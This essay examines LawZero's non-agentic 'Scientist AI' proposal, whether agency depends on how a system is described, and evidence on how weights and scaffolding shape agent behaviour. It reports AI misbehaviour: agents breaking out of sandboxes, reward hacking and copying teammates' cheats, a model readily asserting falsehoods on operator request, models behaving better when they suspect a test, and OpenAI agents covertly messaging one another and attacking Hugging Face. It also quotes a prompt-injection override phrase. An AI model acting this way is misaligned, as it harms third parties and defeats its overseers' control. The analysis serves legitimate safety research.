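Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse from their safety case, as well as honest mistakes that result from too little data or computation. They also exclude agents that somebody builds on top of the Predictor, which LawZero is currently researching. Their theorem covers a single Predictor, and they leave open whether several interacting Predictors would remain safe.

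The analysis also excludes hostile inputs, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Contextualization might help, because "ignore previous instructions" would enter the system only as a record that somebody wrote those words. But an attacker could target the contextualization software instead. The analysis assumes that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to make the honest answer lead to harm.

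The designers must still judge whether the dataset contains enough information to recognise the relevant hazards and whether they have chosen the right *H*. Bengio and colleagues remark that a definition of harm that could withstand optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Their definition does not have to meet that standard, because training never optimizes the Predictor against *H*. But an agent that the guardrail supervises might well search for harmful actions that the definition fails to cover.

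### Proposed experiments and progress since July

The 2026 paper contains no experiments, but Bengio and colleagues propose several. To test *R*shell, researchers would train many Predictors from different random starting weights and search narrow loss bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would prove much less. Testers would need about three billion random draws with no dangerous Predictor to conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in a billion is dangerous. Those draws would also have to come from random weights with a low loss, which almost never occur. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics that estimate how common such states are.

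For *C*bad, researchers could choose a harmless stand-in for the dangerous set and test whether features available to the training algorithm, such as gradients and the curvature of the loss, predict which Predictors in a band belong to the stand-in. If they do, training could concentrate in that set by accident. This experiment seems the more practical of the two because it could start with small models.

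Tests of the language assumptions would compare a Predictor's answers to "X is true" and "someone claimed X", and check that its answers stay consistent across paraphrases, translations and contradictions. Researchers could also retrain an existing language model on contextualized data with the new objective, and compare its safety and reasoning with the original's. This would take fewer resources than building a Predictor from scratch, but a good result would be only indirect evidence about a Predictor built that way.

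LawZero has gained funding and computing resources since the paper appeared. LawZero (2026) announced on 27 July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of the Scientist AI at scale. In September, The Korea Times reported in *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that the governments of Canada and Germany had given the organisation CAN$300 million. The same month, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio hypothesised that this year's incidents with AI agents stem from imitation and reinforcement learning, the two sources of goals that the Predictor's training is designed to avoid.

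No working system exists yet. Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027.

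## The view that agency depends on how a system is described

LawZero looks for agency in the weights, while some of its critics look for it in the deployed system. Other researchers think nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first specifying what the system includes and what counts as pursuing a goal.

### The intentional stance

Much of this thinking goes back to Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), which describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, a person works out the result from the thing's materials and the laws of physics. From the design stance, they assume it will work as its makers intended, which is how almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or chips. From the intentional stance, they treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want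 in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. A chess player takes this stance when they expect a computer not to capture a knight because doing so would eventually lose it a rook.

Dennett held that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". This criterion can exclude things, because a predictive strategy can fail, though it may seem too generous given that Dennett applied the strategy to thermostats and quoted an electrician who talked about what lightning wants. Astrology, for example, is a strategy for predicting people that, as far as anyone knows, does not work. Dennett therefore considered belief objective, although an observer can detect it only by trying the strategy and seeing how well it predicts.

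### Four properties and a reference frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, apply similar reasoning to reinforcement learning. They start from a standard definition with four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer has to make a separate choice before checking each condition, and that the four choices together make up a reference frame.

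The most obvious choice in describing a system is where to draw its boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which an observer can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. The boundary of a learning system could enclose its whole neural network and random number generator, or only the last few layers of the network. Some important properties, including which policy is best, depend on the boundary.

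The second condition distinguishes a bird that flaps its wings from a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it. Testing for this condition requires a causal model, and the result depends on which variables the model includes, as Kenton and colleagues say of their own test. System B, for example, carries out the procedure most likely to restore power. An engineer who draws it as a single box will find that the box selects procedures, while one who draws its parts separately will find a predictor that outputs probabilities and a line of code that ranks them.

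Goals are harder to identify because every behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Any behaviour also fits indifference between all outcomes. An observer therefore needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to decide which goals are meaningful.

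Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. The predictor's report on procedure 3 changes when the query mentions new equipment, but the same query always gets the same report, so an observer could call this adaptation or not.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is relative to "arbitrary commitments". Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. They show convincingly that observers have to make choices, but less convincingly that those choices are arbitrary. Speed also depends on the chosen frame of reference, since a train passenger can be at rest relative to the carriage while moving at 100 km/h relative to the track, but anyone who says that the passenger is at rest relative to the track is wrong. Abel and colleagues also leave open how to choose a frame, though they mention predictive power as one possible principle. *Goal-Directedness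 is in the Eye of the Beholder* takes the more radical position that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether by observing behaviour or by probing a model's internal states.

### Calculating which description fits

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already worked out how an observer could use predictive power. They describe a "device" by how it maps inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by the goal it optimises. The observer starts with even odds and updates them with Bayes' rule:

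*P*(agent | behaviour) = *G*/(*G* + *D*),

where *G* is the probability that a weighted mixture of agent descriptions gave to the observed behaviour, and *D* is the same for device descriptions.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a simulated maze with four coloured balloons. A device picks its next move from its last move and what is directly in front of it. An agent heads for one of the balloons, with occasional errors. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were more than 900 to one that it was an agent. When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, the odds were still nearly 100,000 to one that it was an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach.

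In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The calculation favoured a device by about a trillion to one when the agent descriptions allowed no change of goal, and an agent by about 700 trillion to one when they did. The verdict on the same path therefore depended on which descriptions the observer chose. But the choice was not arbitrary, because descriptions of agents that could change goals predicted the path far better than descriptions of devices or of agents with fixed goals.

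The method applies even to a system with no memory. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays go. The network maps board positions to moves. Describing it as a device would take an enormous list of weights, while the description "it wants to win at go" is very short. By this test, a system can be goal-directed without the persistent state that Bengio and colleagues considered necessary in 2025.

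However, Orseau and colleagues assume that somebody has already identified the system. Their calculation compares descriptions of that system but does not determine its boundary.

### One predictor, three boundaries

Suppose the electricity company has an honest predictor. If the boundary encloses only the weights, the inputs are statements and the outputs are probabilities. Saying that the predictor reports the probability that the evidence supports describes this behaviour much more briefly than listing the weights would. As with AlphaGo, an observer could restate this as a goal by saying that the predictor wants to be accurate.

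"The goal of accuracy" could mean giving the report that the evidence supports, or bringing about a world in which the reports turn out to be right. A predictor would answer most questions the same way with either goal. The exceptions are self-fulfilling forecasts, such as the one about the bank, where a predictor with the second goal would favour whichever forecast most reliably made itself true. So attributing "the goal of accuracy" to the weights doesn't settle whether they are dangerous.

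Suppose the boundary also encloses a loop that carries out the procedure most likely to restore power and tries another if it fails. The system's inputs are the state of the electricity grid, and its outputs are switching operations. Someone who knows only that the system is trying to restore power by evening can predict that it will change procedures after a failure. A description without a goal would have to include the weights in full. The agent description is clearly better, although the weights are the same.

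The third boundary encloses the weights and a research team. Each week, the team asks the model to rank five experiments by how much they would reveal about why transformers fail, then performs one of them. If the team picks the top-ranked experiment 95% of the time, an observer can predict most of its choices from the ranking alone, and facts about the individual researchers add little. If it does so 40% of the time, the observer also needs to know what the researchers believe and want.

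Even the 95% figure could be misleading. Suppose that one day the top experiment would injure someone. If the researchers refuse to perform it, "people using a tool" is the better description, but if they go ahead, the team and the predictor together behave much like System B. This difference might appear only in rare, dangerous cases that an observer of the team's ordinary work would never see.

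The frame-dependent view also helps explain how a model and a way of using it could form an agent although neither is one alone, as suggested in the LessWrong discussion of the proposal by Bengio and colleagues. One short rule completely describes the line of code that ranks procedures, and attributing a goal to that code wouldn't help predict what it does. Only the code and the weights together are best described as trying to restore power.

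Raymond D warned against the opposite mistake in the same discussion. Even a language model that behaves like an agent can be viewed as "merely" predicting tokens, so we learn very little about a system from the fact that it has some non-agentic description.

### Characters played by language models

With language models, the thing that has goals could also be a character the system plays. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) distinguishes these characters from the simulator that plays them, which consists of the model, the code that samples its outputs and the user interface. According to the paper, the simulator has no agency or goals of its own, but a character can appear to have both.

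Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and then answers yes or no. A chatbot can play without choosing an object, by giving answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits the answers equally well. They think that characters work similarly. Many possible characters fit the start of a conversation, and each reply rules some out, so there may be no definite character or goal when the conversation begins.

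In another of their examples, a malicious operator prompts a model to sell cars for more than they are worth. One buyer doesn't know a car's age and another doesn't know its mileage, so to play the part well, the model has to deceive the first about the age and the second about the mileage. The prompt supplies the goal, and the weights supply the ability to lie selectively. A different prompt would remove the goal, and a much weaker model couldn't pursue it effectively. The dishonest dealer is a pattern produced by the prompt and the weights together. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) mentions a more innocent case, a language agent whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party.

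The boundary problem can also arise for the character a chatbot plays. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a character with an instinct for survival might try to protect the hardware, every running copy of the chatbot, or only the current conversation. With the right tools, it would act differently in each case. They add that someone tricked into sending real money to a real bank account would take little comfort in learning that the AI was only playing a role.

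Their account covers models that have only been pretrained. They thought the distinction between simulator and character might start to break down after reinforcement learning. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to play many characters, and that further training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The Assistant's goals would then be in the weights in the sense that training has made this character the default.

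Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, ask whether all of an AI assistant's agency comes from the Assistant, the character the model plays. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs characters and has no goals of its own. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask. Some evidence counts against the shoggoth view. When they left out the usual chat formatting and asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats, it treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file. Outside conversations, they usually see no more sign of coherent goals in models trained as assistants than in models that have only been pretrained.

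A coin-flip experiment complicates this view. In the prompt, a user promises to assign the Assistant a dice problem if a coin lands heads, or a program for poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The prompt ends just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%, although the next word was the user's, not the Assistant's. The preference for the more pleasant task persisted across 50 versions, including ones that swapped heads and tails. The pretrained model typically gave the two results equal probability.

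A preference appears to have changed the probability the model assigned to the outcome of a fair coin flip, which is the kind of distortion LawZero wants to keep out of the Predictor. The evidence is imperfect because the model was continuing a text and had not been asked for a forecast. Marks and colleagues think the model itself might have acquired preferences, or the Assistant's traits might leak into other text, but they do not claim to know which.

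They also describe how a system could deceive people even if none of the characters it plays is deceptive. Suppose a model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer well but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play Alice normally but switch to Bob, who really doesn't know the answer, whenever those Olympics come up. An auditor who questioned each character would find no liar, even though an examination of the whole system would show that it conceals information.

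### Comparing descriptions

Philosophers who use interpretation and prediction to identify agents have attributed agency to different things. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that the approach supports attributing beliefs and desires to the language model itself. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, attributes similar states to a virtual entity tied to a conversation's memory, not to the abstract model or the hardware. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, favour the character, which they locate in the exchange between user and model. One objection to such characters is that successive replies may come from different data centres. Keeling and Street answer that the character persists in the conversation, whose record carries over from one reply to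 the next.

Keeling and Street show that there can be reasons to prefer one description over another, so the choice need not be a matter of taste. In their example, two friends play a queen and a bard in Dungeons & Dragons. An observer could predict the game by assuming four minds, one for each player and each character, or by assuming only the two players, who know how their characters should behave. The second description is better because it is simpler and also covers the moments when a player drops the role to discuss the rules, so the queen has no mind of her own.

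Their other comparison is with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. If two castaways separately guessed what Wilson was thinking, they would have no reason to agree, because the ball does nothing that could correct them. A chatbot's character replies, so two users who make the same wrong guess about it can use its replies to correct that guess in the same way.

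Keeling and Street conclude that characters plausibly have minds, partly because they find no unified mind in the model that could be playing them. The coin-flip result is some evidence against that premise. They leave open whether Dennett's theory of mind is correct. A safety argument doesn't depend on the answer, because if we can predict what a system will do by attributing a goal to it, we have a reason for caution whether or not it has a mind.

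Comparing two descriptions by how well they predict a system's answers cannot always decide between them. An honest predictor and a strategic one may have given the same answers to every question so far. An observer would then need a new test on which they differ, or an argument from how training works.

### What a safety argument can still use

On this view, the claim "the Predictor is non-agentic" is incomplete. A safety argument must specify the system boundary, the goals that are ruled out and the inputs for which they are ruled out. A complete claim could be that, for a stated class of queries, the weights produce the report that the evidence supports, regardless of how anyone will use it. This claim doesn't mention agency, and its truth doesn't depend on how an observer describes the system.

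The same goes for claims about harm, such as LawZero's theorem. An explosion at a substation is equally harmful whether or not anyone describes the deployment as an agent.

A safety argument cannot establish a claim within one boundary, such as the weights, and then apply it to another, such as System B. To assess harm, the boundary should include whatever turns a report into an action. In the research team's case, that includes the researchers, so their willingness to refuse a dangerous experiment becomes a property of the system. Someone could test this willingness by putting such an experiment at the top of the list and stepping in before anyone performed it.

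## What experiments and incidents show about weights and scaffolding

Experiments can test how much a system's behaviour depends on its weights by running different models in the same scaffold, and how much it depends on the scaffold by running the same model in different ones. It matters whether these experiments measure ability (what a system can do) or inclination (what it tends to do when it has a choice), because an agent that never cheats on a test might not know how, and a more capable version might cheat constantly.

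### Ability in different scaffolds

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in programming, web browsing, science and customer service.

On two benchmarks they compared a task-specific scaffold with a general-purpose one. The task-specific scaffold gave the models tailored instructions or tools, such as special commands for editing code. It was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons when agents had to reproduce the results of research papers, and in 11 of 12 when they had to fix software bugs. If the choice of scaffold made no difference, it would win at least 9 of 12 about 7% of the time and at least 11 of 12 about 0.3% of the time. (This assumes independent comparisons, which is not quite right, because some of them used the same model with more or less reasoning.)

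The best scaffold also depended on the model. On a web-browsing benchmark, Anthropic's Claude models did better with a scaffold called BrowserUse, and OpenAI's models did better with one called SeeAct. Statisticians call this an interaction. Suppose one model scores 40% in the first scaffold and 30% in the second, while another scores 30% and 40%. The two models are equally good on average, and so are the two scaffolds, but each model scores 10 percentage points higher in the scaffold that suits it, so nobody can say how much of the 40% comes from the weights.

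Changing the weights while keeping the scaffold fixed sometimes made little difference. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini, which cost about a fifth as much, scored 27%.

A scaffold can also make a model look more or less capable than it is. Kapoor and colleagues discarded the results from one customer-service scaffold because it contained examples from the test, which they discovered only by searching the records of finished runs. On three other benchmarks, agents ran into a crashing browser, a missing file or a similar obstacle in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed.

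When an experimenter changes only the scaffold, the weights may also have changed without the experimenter knowing. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies replace the weights behind a model's name without notice, and that resellers may offer compressed versions under the same name.

These results date from 2025. Developers now train models on agent tasks, and a model that has learned to plan, take notes and check its work depends less on its scaffold, so the advantage of task-specific scaffolds may have shrunk. Measuring this would require repeating the comparison with current models.

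### The same temptation with different weights

Anthropic tests inclination by placing its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counting how often they use credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.2 in 3.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%.

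The rate fell 13-fold between two versions of Mythos. A loss of ability probably doesn't explain the drop, because the newer version was better at finding software flaws. Training apparently changed what the model was inclined to do. However, Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. If Mythos 5 had behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test, suspecting one in 92% of scenarios would have cut its rate from 39% to 3.1%. The figures alone cannot rule out such an effect.

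Another version, Mythos 5.1, shows how weights affect the response to an operator's instructions. Anthropic found that it was more likely than recent Claude models to go along with system prompts, which contain those instructions, when they asked it to assert claims it knew to be false. The prompt supplies the aim of deceiving someone, as with the dishonest car dealer described by Shanahan and colleagues, but training determines how readily the model adopts that aim.

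DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, share a pretrained base, but R1-Zero went through intensive reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On the same tasks in the same environments, R1-Zero engaged in reward hacking substantially more often than V3. This is consistent with the idea that rewarding outcomes makes a dangerous agent more likely, although V3 is not a pure predictor, since DeepSeek also trained it to be a useful assistant.

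A model that has only been pretrained is the closest existing thing to a pure predictor, but there is much less evidence about the inclinations of such models. In the coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues, the assistant showed a preference for the pleasanter task and the pretrained model typically did not, as LawZero's account would predict. However, the experiment measured one word in a text, not what a model does with tools over many steps.

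Putting a pretrained model in an agent scaffold would not fully settle the matter, because the model might imitate the cheating in its prompt without having any preference about the score.

### The same weights in different company

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) kept the weights fixed and changed what the agents could read. The 17 experiments involved about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. It could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but its instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

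When agents using OpenAI's model gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of each member's code, marked as accepted or rejected. When the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Part of the difference between 7% and 94% comes from telling the team agents, in one sentence of their instructions, that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading this sentence, even though they had no cheat to copy. Without the sentence, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

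Vaid also varied the number of accepted cheats in the record for three OpenAI models:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Each row shows the effect of changing the record while the weights stay fixed, and each column shows the reverse. Both effects are large. One accepted cheat added 77 percentage points for gpt-4.1 but 41 for gpt-5.6-terra.

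Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That record is still compatible with a cheating rate of up to about 3.5%, and the result may not extend to other tests. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues (2026) found an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copying teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. But whatever the reason for Opus 5.5's behaviour, it shows that seeing an accepted cheat does not lead every model to cheat.

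A teammate's cheat could influence agents by showing them how to cheat, which affects their ability, or by suggesting that cheating is allowed, which affects their inclination. Vaid found evidence of both. The 30 agents that worked alone needed no example to cheat, so they already had the ability. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line about an audit reversing the cheat's acceptance, although the displayed code was the same. But the example also mattered, because in another experiment 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing cheats, all but one of which an AI reviewer had rejected.

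The inclination to cheat that agents acquired after seeing an accepted cheat was mostly stored outside the weights. When these agents received a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%. Most of the effect disappeared with the conversation, as one would expect of a stateless model.

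Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating evidently depends on the task too.

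Vaid argues that researchers miss this kind of misalignment when they treat reward hacking as a property of a single model and test agents in isolation. Vaid is right about the testing, but each OpenAI model already had the disposition to copy an accepted cheat, which tests on lone agents never triggered. A claim that a model does not cheat must therefore cover inputs written by other agents, including agents that have cheated successfully.

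Agents that share a message channel do not all respond the same way. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that Google DeepMind gave 100 agents based on its Gemini models 71 mathematical conjectures to work on and told them not to cheat. One found a way to exploit the grader, and the method spread within 27 minutes. Overall, 14% of the agents cheated and about a quarter reported the cheating. Similar agents presumably behaved differently because of chance and their different histories, so one agent's behaviour is weak evidence about either its weights or its scaffold.

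### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. It intended them to work separately and without internet access. About 1,200 agents found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software service. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the exercises were scored. The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research.

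Nobody had asked the agents to do this, and it could not have improved their results. They had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the exercises, but expected a grader to read their records and disqualify them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks.

Several features of the setup contributed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and that some of those 198 may be impossible. They made up 22% of all the exercises but 93% of the ones the agents discussed, so the agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved exercise as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the discussion.

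OpenAI had run the exercises without the safeguards it uses in its products. After the incident, it measured how often a model would break into outside infrastructure during the same exercises. According to OpenAI's technical report, running the model in the standard Codex scaffold with the system prompt that customers' agents receive could reduce this tendency to less than 1% of its original level. This drop is larger than the 13-fold drop between the two versions of Mythos, although the tests are too different for a direct comparison. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI does not name the model. It may not be the one mainly responsible for the attack, because OpenAI had shut that one down.

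Training also contributed to the attacks. METR attributes about 95% of the attacking agents to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers. This split depends partly on how many agents of each model OpenAI launched and how long they ran, so it is not a direct measure of how inclined each model was to attack. The training records are better evidence. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the environment became more frequent during one of the research model's training runs, and that some earned rewards. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied the software and received a high score, which made similar behaviour more likely.

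The agents' communication has a similar history. OpenAI trains some models to delegate work to other agents through an official tool. During training, agents without this tool occasionally improvised their own communication channels, and the more serious cases, such as sharing data, became much more common as one run progressed. OpenAI believes the habit began as a generalisation from using the official tool.

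METR found that over 90% of the agents that had been on the message board for several hours before the attack took part in it. This looks like the contagion in Vaid's experiments, but Vaid chose which agents would see a cheat, whereas these agents found the board themselves. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that they probably found it because they were already looking for ways to cheat. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, only 6% reached the board, and the other 94% might have been less easily influenced. Some agents that reached the board refused to take part, including one quoted by OpenAI that described the activity as "clearly infrastructure hacking" and left.

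The incident also provides evidence about ability. Agents on the board divided up the work, kept backups of their notes and recruited others for risky experiments. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and METR counted 429 signed messages from at least 19 agents. Although the agents often got in each other's way, they did all this without instructions or tools for it from OpenAI's scaffold, so a large part of the skill of organising a project must have been in the weights.

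This is a problem for anyone who tries to show that a system is safe by reading its scaffold. An auditor who read OpenAI's code and permissions would have concluded that the agents could not talk to one another, but they did so through a service meant for installing software. Leaving out a tool limits a capable model only if nothing else in its environment can serve the same purpose.

METR's account also has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. Their remit did not cover how training produced the behaviour, so the evidence about training comes only from OpenAI.

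### Explanations from training and from the setup

In September 2026, Bengio attributed such incidents mainly to imitation and reinforcement learning, which now rewards correct reasoning and completed tasks as well as human approval. After training, the model keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming. Bengio uses words like "seek" and "try" as shorthand for this pattern, without claiming that the models have experiences. Larger models trained for longer are better at finding actions that would earn a reward, so Bengio expects the misbehaviour to become more severe unless companies change how they train.

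The wasted effort at Hugging Face fits this explanation well. The agents worked for days as if a reward depended on satisfying a strict grader, although none did. OpenAI's training records also fit the explanation.

Bengio's account of cooperation, that agents with overlapping goals have an incentive to work together, is less complete. METR describes agents that risked failing their own exercise to gather information for other agents, although this did not improve their own scores. Some thought they had already spoiled their chances and had little to lose. For others, the habit of collaboration that OpenAI describes seems a better explanation than a calculation about rewards.

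The Mythos results are also some evidence against the prediction that severity grows with capability, since the newer version was more capable but left its sandbox far less often. Bengio could reply that the model had become better at recognising tests, or that a lower rate of minor violations is weak evidence about rare and serious ones. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the prediction harder to test.

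Other explanations focus on the setup. In Ramesh (2026), *When the sandbox won't hold*, Daniel Alabi, an assistant professor at the University of Illinois, argues that OpenAI relied on a judgement of the model's intent made when the test began. An agent that runs for days may gain new abilities. Alabi thinks each new ability should prompt a review of which tools the agent may use and whether the task should continue.

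This explains why OpenAI did not stop the agents sooner, whereas Bengio tries to explain why they started. The two accounts are compatible, and if the incident required both causes, there may be no way to say how much of it was due to each.

The effect of a system prompt depends on the weights, because they determine how the model responds to it. Training that makes a model more obedient could strengthen the prompt's effect, while training that teaches it to put a high score above its instructions could eliminate that effect. Suppose that better weights reduce the rate of break-ins 13-fold and a better scaffold reduces it 100-fold. Using both would reduce it 1,300-fold if the effects were independent. But the 100-fold figure applies to a particular combination of prompt, scaffold and weights, so an operator who changes the model cannot assume that it still holds.

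### An experiment that would separate the positions

Nobody trained any of these systems with LawZero's method. They all learned to imitate ordinary human text, and most also went through reinforcement learning. Bengio and colleagues want to avoid both of these sources of goals. The high rates of cheating are therefore evidence that ordinary training can produce the problem LawZero describes, but they do not show that a Predictor would cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 shows that ordinary training can also produce a model that resists one form of the problem.

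Supporters of both positions can accept that a scaffold with a goal makes a system pursue that goal, so demonstrating it again would do little to settle the disagreement. A useful experiment would test for behaviour that the scaffold's code does not explain. Researchers could train one model with LawZero's recipe and another with ordinary pretraining and reinforcement learning, using the same source material for both, until the two were about equally good at predicting new facts.

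Vaid's programming problem could serve as the test. The researchers would write one honest solution and one cheat, so that neither model would need to be able to invent them. Each model would estimate how likely each solution is to pass the tests and how likely it is to follow the written rules. One scaffold would submit the solution rated more likely to pass. Another would do the same after excluding any solution rated less than 50% likely to follow the rules. Each query would describe the scaffold.

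The first scaffold would submit the cheat with either model, so the submission is not evidence about the weights. The evidence comes from the model's estimate of the probability that the cheat follows the rules. An honest model might report 2% in both scaffolds, while a model that learned in training to get code accepted might report 2% where the estimate has no effect and 90% where a low estimate would block the cheat.

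If only the conventionally trained model changed its estimate, that would be good evidence for LawZero's view that training determines whether a model has hidden goals. If both models changed their estimates, the recipe would have failed to remove either the goals or the imitation of people who have them. If neither model changed its estimate, even under strong pressure, hidden goals would look less important and the case for focusing on the scaffold would be stronger.

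The researchers should then repeat the test with a record of teammates' cheats that were accepted. The wording of the question matters because acceptance is evidence of what the graders tolerate, so an honest model could reasonably raise its estimate that a cheat is permitted. It should not raise its estimate that the cheat follows the written rules, because those have not changed.

Nobody can run the full experiment until a capable Predictor exists, although LawZero's proposal to retrain an existing language model would allow a rough version sooner. AI companies could already run a simpler experiment by putting checkpoints of one model from before and after each stage of reinforcement learning into the same scaffold, with the same faulty test and the same record of cheats. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the similar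 aim of finding out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. A sudden rise in cheating between two checkpoints would be much better evidence about training than a comparison of finished models from different companies, which differ in many other ways.

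## Whether a non-agentic model can be kept from being made into an agent

Even if experiments found no hidden goals in a Predictor, anyone who could query it might still write a loop that uses its answers to pursue a goal. The claim about enforcement is that nobody will build a more dangerous system in this way. It becomes harder to defend as access spreads. If ten customers each have a 1% chance of building such a system in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 10%. With 10,000 copies of the weights in circulation and a chance of only 0.1% for each holder, it is over 99.99%. (Both figures assume that the holders decide independently.)

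### A boundary that training cannot enforce

The LessWrong note *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that safety cases for AI often place the danger outside a boundary and assume that the boundary will hold. For the Scientist AI, the danger is goal-directedness, and the boundary is the absence of a scaffold that supplies it. The note calls enforcing this boundary "a governance commitment, not a property of the artifact". A theorem about training cannot rule out that someone will later add such a scaffold with a few lines of code.

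The note attributes three quotations to the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues. The first, about a training objective independent of real-world interactions, omits two words but keeps the meaning. The other two, that a system "can easily be given goal-directedness through deployment scaffolding" and that it often behaves like an agent through imitation, match the wording of the March 2026 overview by Fornasiere and colleagues. The overview is describing language models trained on human text, but the note applies both quotations to the Scientist AI, whose training is meant to prevent this kind of imitation. These errors don't undermine the note's argument, because Bengio and colleagues concede in their paper, in different words, that users could turn the Scientist AI into an agent.

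The Scientist AI has a scaffold by design, and LawZero's theorem applies only if that scaffold includes the guardrail. To keep the model from being made into an agent, a developer therefore has to keep that scaffold in place and prevent others from being added. The developer's ability to do either depends on who holds the weights.

### Three kinds of access

A developer might sell answers through an interface, give a customer unrestricted queries to a model on the developer's servers, or lose control of the weights through release or theft. Different protections survive in each case:

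| Protection | Answers through an interface | Unrestricted queries | A copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail and limits on questions | Yes | Only if the customer adds them | Only if the holder adds them |
| Logs and the power to cut off access | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protection against retraining | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gaps in the model's knowledge | Yes | Until the customer supplies the information | Until the holder supplies the information |

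Fornasiere and colleagues write that access to the Scientist AI will need to be restricted and regulated, but are optimistic that two rules might be enough for a safe public interface. Users could ask only factual questions, and none about the behaviour of agents, such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. Another instance of the Scientist AI would filter out forbidden questions and those likely to cause significant harm.

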